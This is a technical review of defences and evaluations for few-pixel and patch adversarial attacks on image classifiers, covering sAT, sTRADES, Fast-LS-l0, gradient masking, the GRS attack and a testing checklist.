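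sAT and sTRADES are still the reference models for this kind of training. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used them as its only two models trained on few-pixel attacks.

### Larger pictures and traffic signs

The same training also works on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The table combines results from Zhong and Liu with later ones from Zhong and colleagues.

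| Data | Picture size | Pixels the attacker may change | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 10 | sAT | 67.0% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 10 | sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 224×224 | 200 | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 224×224 | 200 | sTRADES | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Traffic signs | 224×224 | 600 | sAT | 99.8% | 85.4% |
| Traffic signs | 32×32 | 12 | sAT | 98.4% | 43.2% |
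| Traffic signs | 32×32 | 12 | sTRADES | 97.8% | 67.4% |

Undefended networks scored between 0% and 0.3% under the same attacks on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and the larger traffic signs. On ImageNet-100, sAT had higher clean accuracy than the undefended network, 86.2% against 83.0%, but the test used only 500 pictures, so the difference could be due to chance.

The attacker may change 1.2% of the pixels in both traffic-sign experiments, but sAT's robust accuracy is 85.4% at the larger image size and 43.2% at the smaller one. The networks differ, which may explain part of the gap, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Sparse-RS has far fewer combinations to search in a small image, so it succeeds much more often. If that is the main reason, the 85.4% is partly due to the attack running out of queries. Many of the original photographs were also much smaller than 224×224, and enlarging them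 gave the search more pixels to try without adding detail to the sign. A developer who tests on large images should check whether robust accuracy is still falling when the attack stops.

### From ten pixels to one

None of these models was trained specifically against one-pixel attacks. The ten-pixel results are still relevant, because a model's true accuracy under one-pixel attacks can't be lower than under ten-pixel attacks.

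The 71.6% measured for sTRADES isn't a guaranteed minimum, since sAA may have missed changes that work. Suppose sAA fails on 716 of 1,000 pictures, but 100 of those have a successful ten-pixel change that it didn't find. The true ten-pixel accuracy is then 61.6%. Some of the missed changes might involve only one pixel, so the true one-pixel accuracy could be anywhere between 61.6% and the clean accuracy of 89.8%.

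*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gets closer to one pixel with the sAT model trained for 20-pixel attacks. These are its robust accuracies under sAA, next to the clean accuracy that Zhong and Liu reported:

| Pixels the attacker may change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% |
| 5 | 72.9% |
| 10 | 59.2% |
| 15 | 47.2% |
| 20 | 35.2% |
| 30 | 19.5% |

At five pixels, this model is about 13 points more accurate than the model trained on l2 changes. Adding an early version of the newer attack GRS lowers sAT's five-pixel accuracy only to 70.5%.

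Up to 20 pixels, this model loses about two and a half percentage points of accuracy for each extra pixel the attacker changes. If the first pixel had the same effect, accuracy under a one-pixel attack would be about 82%, but this is only a guess from the shape of the curve. The first pixel may do more damage than the average of the first five, because the attacker changes the most damaging pixel first. Testing every extreme colour at every pixel would remove most of the guesswork.

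Someone who needs protection only against one-pixel attacks might also train a model for that purpose. The best training budget for 20-pixel attacks was six times the test budget, which would suggest training on six pixels, though the best multiple may differ for such a small budget. In the sAT results, the 20-pixel model did at least as well at 10 and 15 pixels as the models trained for those budgets, so there is no sign that training for a larger budget hurts at a smaller one. A published sTRADES model is therefore a sensible place to start.

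For one-pixel attacks, a developer could also replace sPGD with a complete search of the extreme colours. At 100,000 classifications a second, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set would take a little over an hour, and 100 passes nearly five days. The developer could instead use sPGD for most of the training and the complete search for the last few passes. This would remove the risk, at least for extreme colours, that the model has learned to make sPGD miss attacks that would succeed.

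### Why one attack step is not enough

Training with 20 attack steps is slow. On one RTX 6000 Ada graphics card, sTRADES takes five and a half hours on CIFAR-10 and 15 days on ImageNet-100. For l-infinity attacks, developers can often save time by using a single step. When Zhong and colleagues used a single step with sPGD, 20-pixel robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

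sAT's failure is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. A developer who tested the model only against the training attack would not see the failure. In the next table, Zhong and colleagues apply the changes found by one-step sPGD at full strength or scaled down. At a strength of 0.4, each changed colour value moves by only 40% of the full change.

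| Training budget | Clean | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.6 | Full strength | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 pixels | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 pixels | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

The models classify fully attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones, so they must have learned to use the altered pixels as a clue to the right label.

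The table also helps show that the training attack failed because it changed the wrong pixels. With l-infinity attacks, catastrophic overfitting usually happens because the training attack makes changes of the wrong size. The model withstands a full step but fails against a smaller step in the same direction. Here, scaling the changes down does only modest damage, while sAA fools the model on every picture. Zhong and colleagues also found that one-step sPGD and sAA chose almost entirely different pixels.

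This is expected from a single gradient step, because the slope predicts large changes poorly and the attack can't correct a bad choice. Established fixes for l-infinity training don't address this problem. One-step sAT still had a robust accuracy of 0.0% with one such fix, GradAlign, which keeps the gradients on clean and attacked pictures similar.

Letting the attack change more pixels during training makes it more likely to include the right ones. But in one-step sAT, a model trained with a 120-pixel budget still has no robustness, and its clean accuracy drops to 32.5%.

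### An uneven loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that few-pixel training is also inherently harder because small updates to the model can abruptly change what it should learn next. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel, and only pixels A and B matter. Changing A gives a loss of 2.01 and changing B gives 2.00, so the attack changes A. The model's update then lowers A's loss to 1.99, which makes B the worst pixel. The worst-case loss has fallen by only 0.01, but the next update has to deal with a different part of the picture and may need to change quite different weights.

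Two lemmas describe this behaviour in general. One is that if the model's outputs change smoothly with its parameters, so does the worst-case loss. A small update can therefore change that loss only slightly, as in the fall from 2.01 to 2.00.

The other lemma concerns the gradient of that loss, which tells the training in which direction to move. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters before and after an update, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst changes to the picture for each. The gradients can then differ by at most

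$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + L_{\theta x}\,\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert + 4L_\theta$$

The three L's are constants that limit how quickly the model's outputs and their gradients can change. When the update is tiny, the first term almost vanishes but the other two remain, so the gradient may jump however small the update is. The possible jump is larger when the worst changes to the image before and after the update are further apart.

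For two attacks on 120 pixels each, the Euclidean distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can be as large as 26.8, compared with at most 3.5 under an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and at most 1 under an l2 limit of 0.5. The lemma is therefore a plausible explanation for the trouble with large pixel budgets. It explains less about one-pixel training, where the distance is at most 2.4, which is below the l-infinity maximum. The lemma also gives only an upper limit on the jump, so it can't prove that large jumps happen.

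Measurements suggest that they do, even with one pixel. Zhong and colleagues compared the training gradients produced by a one-step attack and by a much longer one. The average distance between them was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks and less than 0.001 for l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. They call this a difference of five orders of magnitude, but the averages differ by a factor of about 17,000 to 44,000. The loss surface also curved more sharply for one-pixel attacks than for the other three, and the curvature increased with the pixel budget.

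However, only the few-pixel models in this comparison suffered from catastrophic overfitting, so the overfitting may have caused some of the unevenness rather than resulted from it. The early-stopping experiment is better evidence that the two are connected, because that single change kept the gradients small and prevented the overfitting.

### Making one-step training work

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-l0, tries to smooth the loss with two main ingredients.

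Soft labels replace a label such as "cat" with probabilities such as "85% cat, 10% dog, 5% other". Fast-LS-l0 gets them from self-adaptive training, which keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each picture. It starts using these averages halfway through training. According to the theory, soft labels lower the limit on how quickly the worst-case loss can change.

A trade-off loss mixes the loss on clean pictures with the loss on attacked ones:

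$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\text{clean}) + \alpha\,L(\text{attacked})$$

The clean part of the loss doesn't depend on the attack, so it doesn't jump when the worst pixel changes. With α at 0.75, the value used in the experiments, the distance term in the gradient bound shrinks by a quarter and the last term falls from 4L_θ to 3.5L_θ. The TRADES loss has both a clean part and a soft label for the attacked picture, which is the model's prediction on the clean one.

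Fast-LS-l0 also adds random changes to some pixels before the attack starts, so that training covers more positions. The table shows the robust accuracy of one-step training under 20-pixel attacks as these parts are combined.

| Loss | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (sAT) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
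| TRADES, attack on the ordinary loss | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack on the TRADES penalty | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The trade-off loss does little by itself, which fits the small improvement in the bound. Self-adaptive labels help much more, but the theory can't fully explain why. It covers every kind of soft label, yet ordinary label smoothing, which gives each wrong class the same small probability, left robust accuracy at 0.0%. Labels based on the model's earlier predictions may help for another reason, such as preventing the model from fitting each new attack too closely. Robust accuracy also fell from 63.0% to 55.4% when the running average was given a shorter memory, with half its weight on the latest prediction instead of a tenth.

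Here is how the complete method compares with 20-step training on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Attack steps | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with self-adaptive labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

The main reason to choose Fast-LS-l0 is that it takes less than a sixth of the time to train. Zhong and colleagues describe it as only 2.5% less robust than 20-step sTRADES, meaning the improved version with 65.5% robust accuracy. Compared with the original sTRADES, it is 1.3 points more robust but loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy. That is a poor tradeoff for most uses, because the original sTRADES classifies more pictures correctly overall unless more than about 85% of them are attacked.

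Fast-LS-l0 also seems to depend less on misleading gradients than the original sTRADES, so its measured robust accuracy may be closer to the true value. Its accuracy is 67.2% under the stronger sPGD version and 63.0% under sAA, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 20 points for the original sTRADES. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* doesn't test Fast-LS-l0, so it can't confirm this with the newer attack.

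Training time falls similarly on other data. On ImageNet-100, Zhong and colleagues cut it from 359 hours to 44, while robust accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.4% and clean accuracy from 84.8% to 82.4%. On the 32×32 traffic signs, one-step training took seven minutes and reached 63.2% robust accuracy. Training with 20-step sAT, self-adaptive labels and noise took about an hour and gave the best result on those signs. It raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 77.6% and left clean accuracy at 98.4%. sTRADES is therefore not always the better starting point for these techniques.

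The choice of network can matter more than the number of attack steps. With Fast-LS-l0 on CIFAR-10, a small ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, reached 78.6% robust accuracy, compared with 63.0% for a PreActResNet-18 with a similar number of parameters. A small Swin Transformer reached only 58.9%. Zhong and colleagues don't give clean accuracies for the ConvNeXt or the Swin Transformer, so a developer would need to check how much the extra robustness lowers clean accuracy.

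### What theory guarantees

A model might also resist attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) proves a limit on this gap for a simple two-class classifier. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, adds up the rest, and chooses the class by the sign of the sum. If an attacker makes one input enormous, its product is among those discarded.

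With probability at least 1 − δ, the error under attack of the trained classifier exceeds that of the best classifier of this kind by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\,\log\frac{en\left[\binom{d}{2k}+\binom{d}{2}\right]}{d}} + 5\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of input variables, n the number of training examples, k the number of variables the attacker may change, and c a constant whose value Delgosha and colleagues don't give. The limit shrinks towards zero as n grows, and it holds for any distribution of the data.

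The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. With 3,072 variables, 50,000 examples and a one-variable attack, the first term is about 1.1 if c is 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. With 52 sensors and 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.27, and the second adds 0.16 at 95% confidence.

The result doesn't cover deep networks such as those trained with sAT and sTRADES. It also assumes that the training attack always finds a successful change if one exists, which sPGD can't guarantee in 20 steps, let alone in one.

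## Testing whether the defence holds

A model can score well under attack because the attack is weak, and the score is least trustworthy when the developer tests with the same attack used in training. Few-pixel research has two clear examples. The apparent robustness was almost entirely false in the first, while much of it was real in the second, although testing with the training attack greatly overstated it.

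### Models that resist only their own attack

Croce and Hein designed their gradient-based attack, PGD0, for training as well as testing. Zhong and Liu used it to train two CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with TRADES, then attacked both with a budget of 20 pixels. The table shows accuracy on the full test set, except for CornerSearch, which they ran on 1,000 pictures.

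| Attack | Ordinary training with PGD0 | TRADES with PGD0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| SparseFool | 62.8% | 85.1% |
| PGD0 | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| CornerSearch | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| sPGD, stronger version | 9.9% | 27.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| sAA | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The TRADES model keeps about two thirds of its correct answers under PGD0, but only one in 20 under sAA. Models trained only on tiny l-infinity changes did slightly better under sAA, with 5.3% to 6.7%, so training on PGD0 protected less against few-pixel attacks than training that never included a large change.

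The same training also failed on larger pictures. The network's accuracy fell to 1.8% on ImageNet-100 with 200 pixels changed, and to zero on traffic signs with 600 changed. Here the projected version of sPGD, a gradient attack, produced both results by itself. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, reduced accuracy only to 6.8% and 37.6% respectively. A developer who tested the traffic-sign model only with Sparse-RS would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

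### How gradient masking hides successful changes

sAT and sTRADES, the two models trained on sPGD, hold up much better, but sPGD is still a poor test of them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives these accuracies for 20-pixel attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, stronger version | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
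| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |

The first four attacks all use gradients to choose pixels. σ-zero minimises a smooth substitute for the number of changed values, and GreedyPixel changes pixels one at a time in an order fixed at the start. Running only these four would give a false sense of security, because their reliance on gradients is a shared weakness. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, does far more damage.

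Another warning sign is an attack that gains little from a larger pixel budget, because it is probably missing perturbations that would fool the model. When the budget rises from five pixels to 30, sAT's accuracy falls only from 80.1% to 72.0% under the stronger version of sPGD, but from 73.0% to 19.5% under Sparse-RS.

For example, suppose the right class leads by 1, and the attacker can brighten pixel A or pixel B. Based on the slopes at the current picture, brightening A should cut the lead by 0.6 and brightening B by 0.1. But the slope at A reverses partway, so fully brightening A raises the lead by 0.2, while brightening B lowers it by 0.4. An attack that relies on the slopes changes A and continues from a worse position. A random search that checks the result of each change rejects A and keeps B when it tries it.

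Adversarial training can create gradients that lead sPGD away from a weakness that is still there. Each update lowers the loss on the changes that sPGD has just found. It can do this either by removing the weakness or by altering the gradients so that sPGD no longer finds it.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how misleading the gradients are. It stops a search partway, while the model still classifies the picture correctly, and tries adding each remaining pixel in turn. It then calculates the rank correlation between the pixels' true order of usefulness and the order the gradient predicts. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

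| Model | Which pixel to add | Which pixel to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Four l2-trained models | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 |

On sAT and sTRADES, the pixels ranked highest by the gradient therefore tend to be slightly worse than average. Using the gradient to choose among the eight extreme colours works about as well as chance. It gives the best colour in 13% of cases on sAT and 11% on sTRADES, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

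Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking to the shape of the pixel budget, because cutting a change back to k pixels often pulls the attack away from the direction of the gradient. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the budget has the same shape for l2-trained models, on which sPGD beats Sparse-RS. On sAT and sTRADES, Sparse-RS beats sPGD, which suggests that training against sPGD is also a large part of the cause.

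### GRS: the gradient proposes and the loss decides

A gradient can still be useful if the attack checks every move it suggests. Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS, works like this:

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours.
2. Use the gradient to score the unchanged pixels by how much they might help and the changed pixels by how much they seem to be helping already.
3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high scores, and the same number to restore, favouring low ones.
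4. Give each added pixel the extreme colour that the gradient recommends.
5. Classify the new picture. Keep it only if the right class's lead has fallen.
6. Until the attack accepts a move, don't propose the same pixels again unless too few others are left.

The score for adding pixel i is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big)$$

where x is the pixel's present value in colour channel c, from 0 to 1, and g is the slope of the quantity the attack wants to lower. Take a pixel with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and slopes of (−1, 0.4, 0.1). Raising red to 1 should lower the total by 0.8, and setting green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.2 and 0.09. The score is 1.09 and the recommended colour is pure red.

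GRS follows these scores loosely when it adds pixels. A pixel whose score is two standard deviations above the average is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. GRS follows the scores more closely when it chooses which pixels to restore, because on many models the gradient is more reliable for existing changes than for new ones. The same difference in score then makes a pixel 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

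The caution about new pixels has a mathematical reason. If v is the change to a pixel and Δm the resulting change in the lead, the error of the slope's prediction is at most

$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda_i}{2}\lVert v\rVert_2^2$$

where λ limits how fast the slope itself can change. A full change to a colour pixel can make the right-hand side as large as 1.5λ. Moving the same pixel by 8/255, the usual l-infinity limit, gives at most 0.0015λ, about a thousand times less. Gradients that work well for l-infinity attacks can therefore fail completely here.

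Checking the loss matters far more than any other part of GRS. When the attack accepted every move, sTRADES appeared to have a robust accuracy of 87.2% instead of 58.0%. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels would help the attacker, who may change 20 and needs ten of the helpful ones. A search that keeps every move succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

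These are the results for 20-pixel attacks on the two models:

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| sAA | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sAA and GRS together | 31.9% | 56.3% |

On sAT, GRS broke 66 pictures that sAA missed, and sAA broke 58 that GRS missed. If the two attacks were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so neither is clearly stronger. On sTRADES the split was 100 to 33 in favour of GRS, which is far too uneven to be chance. It remains unexplained why GRS beats Sparse-RS on a model whose gradients mislead GRS.

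An earlier version of GRS lowered the figures further, to 32.1% and 55.3%, when it ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000. Also counting the pictures that only sAA broke brings them to about 30.6% and 54.4%. Better searching has therefore lowered the best figure for sTRADES by seven points, and there is no reason to think that the search has found everything. Even so, sTRADES remains substantially robust, whereas none of the nine models trained on l-infinity or l2 changes kept more than 11.1% under sAA and GRS together.

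sAA is still needed alongside GRS. On one l2-trained model, sAA reduced accuracy to 4.7%, while GRS reduced it only to 6.4%. But adding GRS takes relatively little time. On an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while running all three of sAA's attacks on every picture took 527 to 699 seconds.

### Testing every pixel

When an attack can change only one pixel, a developer can avoid most of these problems by trying every extreme colour at every position. A CIFAR-10 picture has 8,192 such changes, so testing 10,000 pictures takes about 82 million classifications, or about 14 minutes at 100,000 a second. The test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it, and it has no random choices or settings to tune.

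If a model classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 pictures correctly and the test finds a successful change for 900 of those 8,980, its robust accuracy against extreme one-pixel changes is exactly 80.8% on this test set. Its accuracy against all one-pixel changes can't be higher, but it may be lower, because the test skips the colours in between. The test also doesn't cover changes to two or more pixels.

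A finer grid would show how much the colours in between matter. Five levels each of red, green and blue give 125 colours, or 128,000 changes per picture. Testing all 10,000 pictures would take about three and a half hours at the same speed. If the finer grid finds successful attacks on only a few more pictures, the extreme colours were probably a good guide, though only an exact verifier can prove that a picture is safe from every colour.

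The idea appears in earlier work. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) notes that an attacker could try every pixel, but its own attack tries only a random selection to save computation. The first stage of Croce and Hein's CornerSearch is the same extreme-colour test.

Others have published complete searches on simpler pictures. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) drew lines at different angles in black-and-white pictures of 16×16 to 80×80 pixels. They trained 75 small convolutional networks on every picture their method could generate, to tell whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, but when the researchers flipped every pixel of every picture, one at a time, they found successful attacks on all 75. Because each pixel has only two possible values, this search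 covers every one-pixel change.

The successful attacks were all on lines close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the right answer changes. But in most of them the flipped pixel was some distance from the line, so it hadn't made the picture ambiguous. Classifying every valid picture correctly evidently doesn't protect a network from a picture with one wrong pixel.

Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, tried all 256 grey levels at each of the 784 pixel positions in the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, about two billion changes for each of three ordinary convolutional networks. The network they describe most thoroughly had an error rate of 0.22% on clean pictures and 2.16% under one-pixel attack.

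Nam and Kil's results give some support to testing only black and white. The grey levels that fooled a network usually formed long unbroken runs, and trying one level in five would have found 99.02% of the attacks. They suggest that an attack works once the pixel passes some threshold. If so, most runs should extend to black or white, and testing those two values would catch them. But Nam and Kil don't report how many runs do, and adversarial training might change the pattern.

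There appears to be no published exhaustive one-pixel result for sAT or sTRADES. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests sAT only at budgets of five pixels or more. A developer who wants to know whether either defence holds against every one-pixel attack would therefore have to run the test.

The test takes longer on large photographs, which have more pixels and are slower to classify. Nam and Kil's shortcut, which skips most grey levels and the outer edge of the picture, could help during development. On one MNIST network, it found 99.1% of the attacks in a tenth of the time. If the model is a remote service that limits queries, OPPSLA, the attack from *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, is a better choice, though its failure to find an attack is much weaker evidence that none exists.

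### The networks and pictures behind the published results

Research on one-pixel attacks has mostly used older networks and small pictures. In an October 2026 review of 32 studies, Morshed and colleagues found that the evidence comes almost entirely from convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet. Almost none of the studies give standardised results for vision transformers or for the image encoders in models that handle both pictures and text. Most of these studies use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or synthetic pictures, and only four use highly varied data.

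A transformer divides a picture into patches before processing it, which might dilute the effect of one pixel. Morshed and colleagues mention this possibility but stress that nobody has tested it systematically. Without such tests, we can't tell whether transformers are safer or weaker. The few-pixel tests of XCiT-S12 provide a little evidence, but they start at 20 pixels.

The studies are also hard to check and compare. The review rates 28 of the 32 as reproducible, but only two provide complete code. The studies use different data, models and measures of success, so a higher success rate in one doesn't mean its attack is better. The review left out work on tabular data and time series, so its conclusions don't extend to one-variable attacks on sensor data.

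Its table of defences wrongly lists AESOP, which searches for attacks and does nothing to stop them, as a defence with a detection rate above 99%. That figure is the share of successful attacks that a shortened search still finds.

### A checklist for testing a defence

1. Finish training, then generate new attacks on the final model instead of reusing altered pictures from an earlier version.

2. Report clean accuracy on the same pictures, and state the denominator of any success rate.

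3. Use both white-box and black-box attacks, and count a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. For few-pixel attacks, sAA and GRS together are a good standard. For one-pixel attacks, add the exhaustive test. If a black-box attack does much better than the white-box ones, suspect gradient masking.

4. Use attack settings suited to the model. For adversarially trained models, sAA's test script makes Sparse-RS begin by swapping 80% of the changed pixels, compared with 30% for ordinary models, and Zhong and Liu found that tuning its settings made the attack stronger. Tune on separate pictures, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does, so that the final test remains a fair one.

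5. Test several budgets, such as one, five, ten and 20 pixels, and at least one far above what the defence should withstand. With enough pixels, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy that stays high at a huge budget means that the attack is failing. Attacks on rows and patches are a useful further check.

6. Plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000. Repeating a random attack also helps. A second run of the earlier version of GRS lowered sTRADES from 58.0% to 55.8%.

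7. Check every success by classifying the altered picture again, counting the changed pixels and confirming that all the values are valid. An error in the attack's code can make a defence look worse than it is.

8. Test enough pictures. If the measured accuracy is about 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly ten points either way with 100 pictures, three with 1,000 and one with 10,000. When comparing two models, use the same pictures for both and look at those on which the results differ. If one model survives 40 attacks that break the other, and the other survives 35 that break the first, the test hasn't shown which is more robust.

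## What rows, patches and larger pixel budgets still break

Models trained on few-pixel attacks lose accuracy steadily as the attacker can change more pixels, and they are especially weak when the changed pixels form a square patch. A few-pixel attacker is allowed to change a small patch, so if such a patch fools the model, the model is less robust to few-pixel attacks than earlier tests suggested.

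### Budgets above 20 pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* takes the sAT model trained for 20-pixel attacks and tests it at budgets of up to 30 pixels. The table counts a picture as broken if either sAA or GRS fools the model. The 20-pixel figure comes from 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the others from 1,000 pictures and an early version of GRS.

| Pixels the attacker may change | sAT's accuracy under both attacks |
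|---|---|
| 5 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 56.4% |
| 15 | 43.6% |
| 20 | 31.9% |
| 30 | 16.7% |

An attacker who can change 30 pixels, or 2.9% of the picture, overturns about four fifths of the model's correct answers, leaving it with 16.7% accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because at this budget each of the two attacks breaks about 30 pictures that the other misses. The model still does much better than those trained on small changes to every pixel, whose accuracy falls below 1%.

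sAT trained on attacks that changed 120 pixels, but this doesn't make it robust to 120-pixel attacks, because a full-length attack can do more damage than the short training attack with a quarter as many pixels.

### How the attack places a patch

Zhong and Liu extended sPGD and Sparse-RS to attacks on rows, patches and other shapes. The few-pixel version of sPGD keeps a score for every pixel. The patch version keeps a score for every position where a patch could go, selects the positions with the highest scores, and turns them into a mask of pixels:

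$$m = \min\big(\mathrm{TConv}(v, k),\, 1\big)$$

Here v has a 1 at each selected position, and k is the shape, such as a 3×3 square of ones. TConv, a transposed convolution, places a copy of the shape at each selected position. Two 3×3 patches cover 18 pixels if they don't overlap. If they share three pixels, the copies add up to 2 there, the minimum reduces this to 1, and the patches cover 15 pixels. To update a position's score, the attack adds up the gradients of all the pixels that a patch there would cover.

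There are far fewer ways to place a patch than to choose the same number of pixels freely. A 5×5 patch can go in 784 positions in a 32×32 picture, while there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 separate pixels.

### Results for rows and patches

The table shows robust accuracy under the patch and row versions of sAA. The CIFAR-10 models use sTRADES and the ImageNet-100 models use sAT. The last column is for models that Zhong and Liu trained on the same shape the attacker uses.

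| Data | Attack | Pixels changed | Undefended | Trained on few-pixel attacks | Trained on this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one row | 32 | 1.0% | 53.9% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | two 3×3 patches | up to 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | two 10×10 patches | up to 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
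| ImageNet-100 | one 14×14 patch | 196 | – | 14.6% | 39.6% |

(The published figure for the missing entry is 1.7%, which is probably a copying error. Four of the five attack results in that row match the CIFAR-10 row for 5×5 patches, and 1.7% is impossible with 500 pictures, each worth 0.2%.)

The shape of the changed area matters more than the number of pixels. A row of 32 pixels does much less damage to sTRADES than a 5×5 patch, which has 25. A likely reason is that a patch can cover a distinctive part of the object, such as an animal's head, while much of a row falls on the background. In Zhong and Liu's examples of successful few-pixel attacks on sAT, most of the changed pixels are on the object, which fits this explanation.

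Training on the shape the attack uses helps a great deal. Compared with few-pixel training, it lowers clean accuracy by at most two points on CIFAR-10 and by about five on ImageNet-100, where two patches still fool the model on more than half of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Zhong and Liu don't report how the patch-trained models do against scattered pixels, so a developer who switches to patch training should test against both patches and scattered pixels.

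Training on a larger number of 3×3 patches prepares a model for two 3×3 patches better than training on larger patches does. With similar numbers of changed pixels, robust accuracy was 72.3% after training on more patches and 67.9% after training on larger ones.

### Why patches lower the few-pixel scores

An attacker who may change any 200 pixels can choose two 10×10 squares. If two such patches fool the model on a picture, a 200-pixel attack can too. Accuracy under a perfect 200-pixel attack therefore can't be higher than accuracy under the patches.

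| Network | Attacker may change | Free choice of pixels | Two patches within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels | 61.2% | 10.0% |
| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 61.7% | 46.7% |

As expected, the undefended networks are less accurate when the attacker has a free choice. The trained networks are more accurate in that case, so the free search must have missed many changes that work.

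On ImageNet-100, the two tests of sAT are directly comparable because both use a ResNet-34 with a clean accuracy of 86.2% and 500 test pictures, and both let the attacker set each pixel to any valid colour. The true robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore at most 10.0%, not 61.2%. If both tests used the same 500 pictures, sAA failed to find a successful change for at least 256 of the 306 pictures counted as robust. A different sample of pictures could shift the result by a few points, but it could not explain the 51-point gap.

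The same pattern appears with Sparse-RS alone. The sAT model's accuracy was 61.4% when the attack could change any 200 pixels, but only 27.8% when those pixels had to lie in two patches.

On CIFAR-10, the comparison depends on whether both tests used the same sTRADES model. The models trained for 10-pixel and 20-pixel attacks both have a clean accuracy of 89.8%, so that figure can't distinguish them. But according to Zhong and Liu's appendix, its further experiments use the 20-pixel setup unless stated otherwise, and these include patch attacks on sTRADES that match the main result of 26.7%. The sample training command published with *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, which covers the same two training methods, also sets the training budget to 120 pixels, the best value for 20-pixel attacks. Both tests therefore very likely used the same model, in which case its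 true 20-pixel accuracy is at most 46.7%, about eight points below the lowest figure from sAA and GRS together. Combining the patches with those attacks would probably lower it further.

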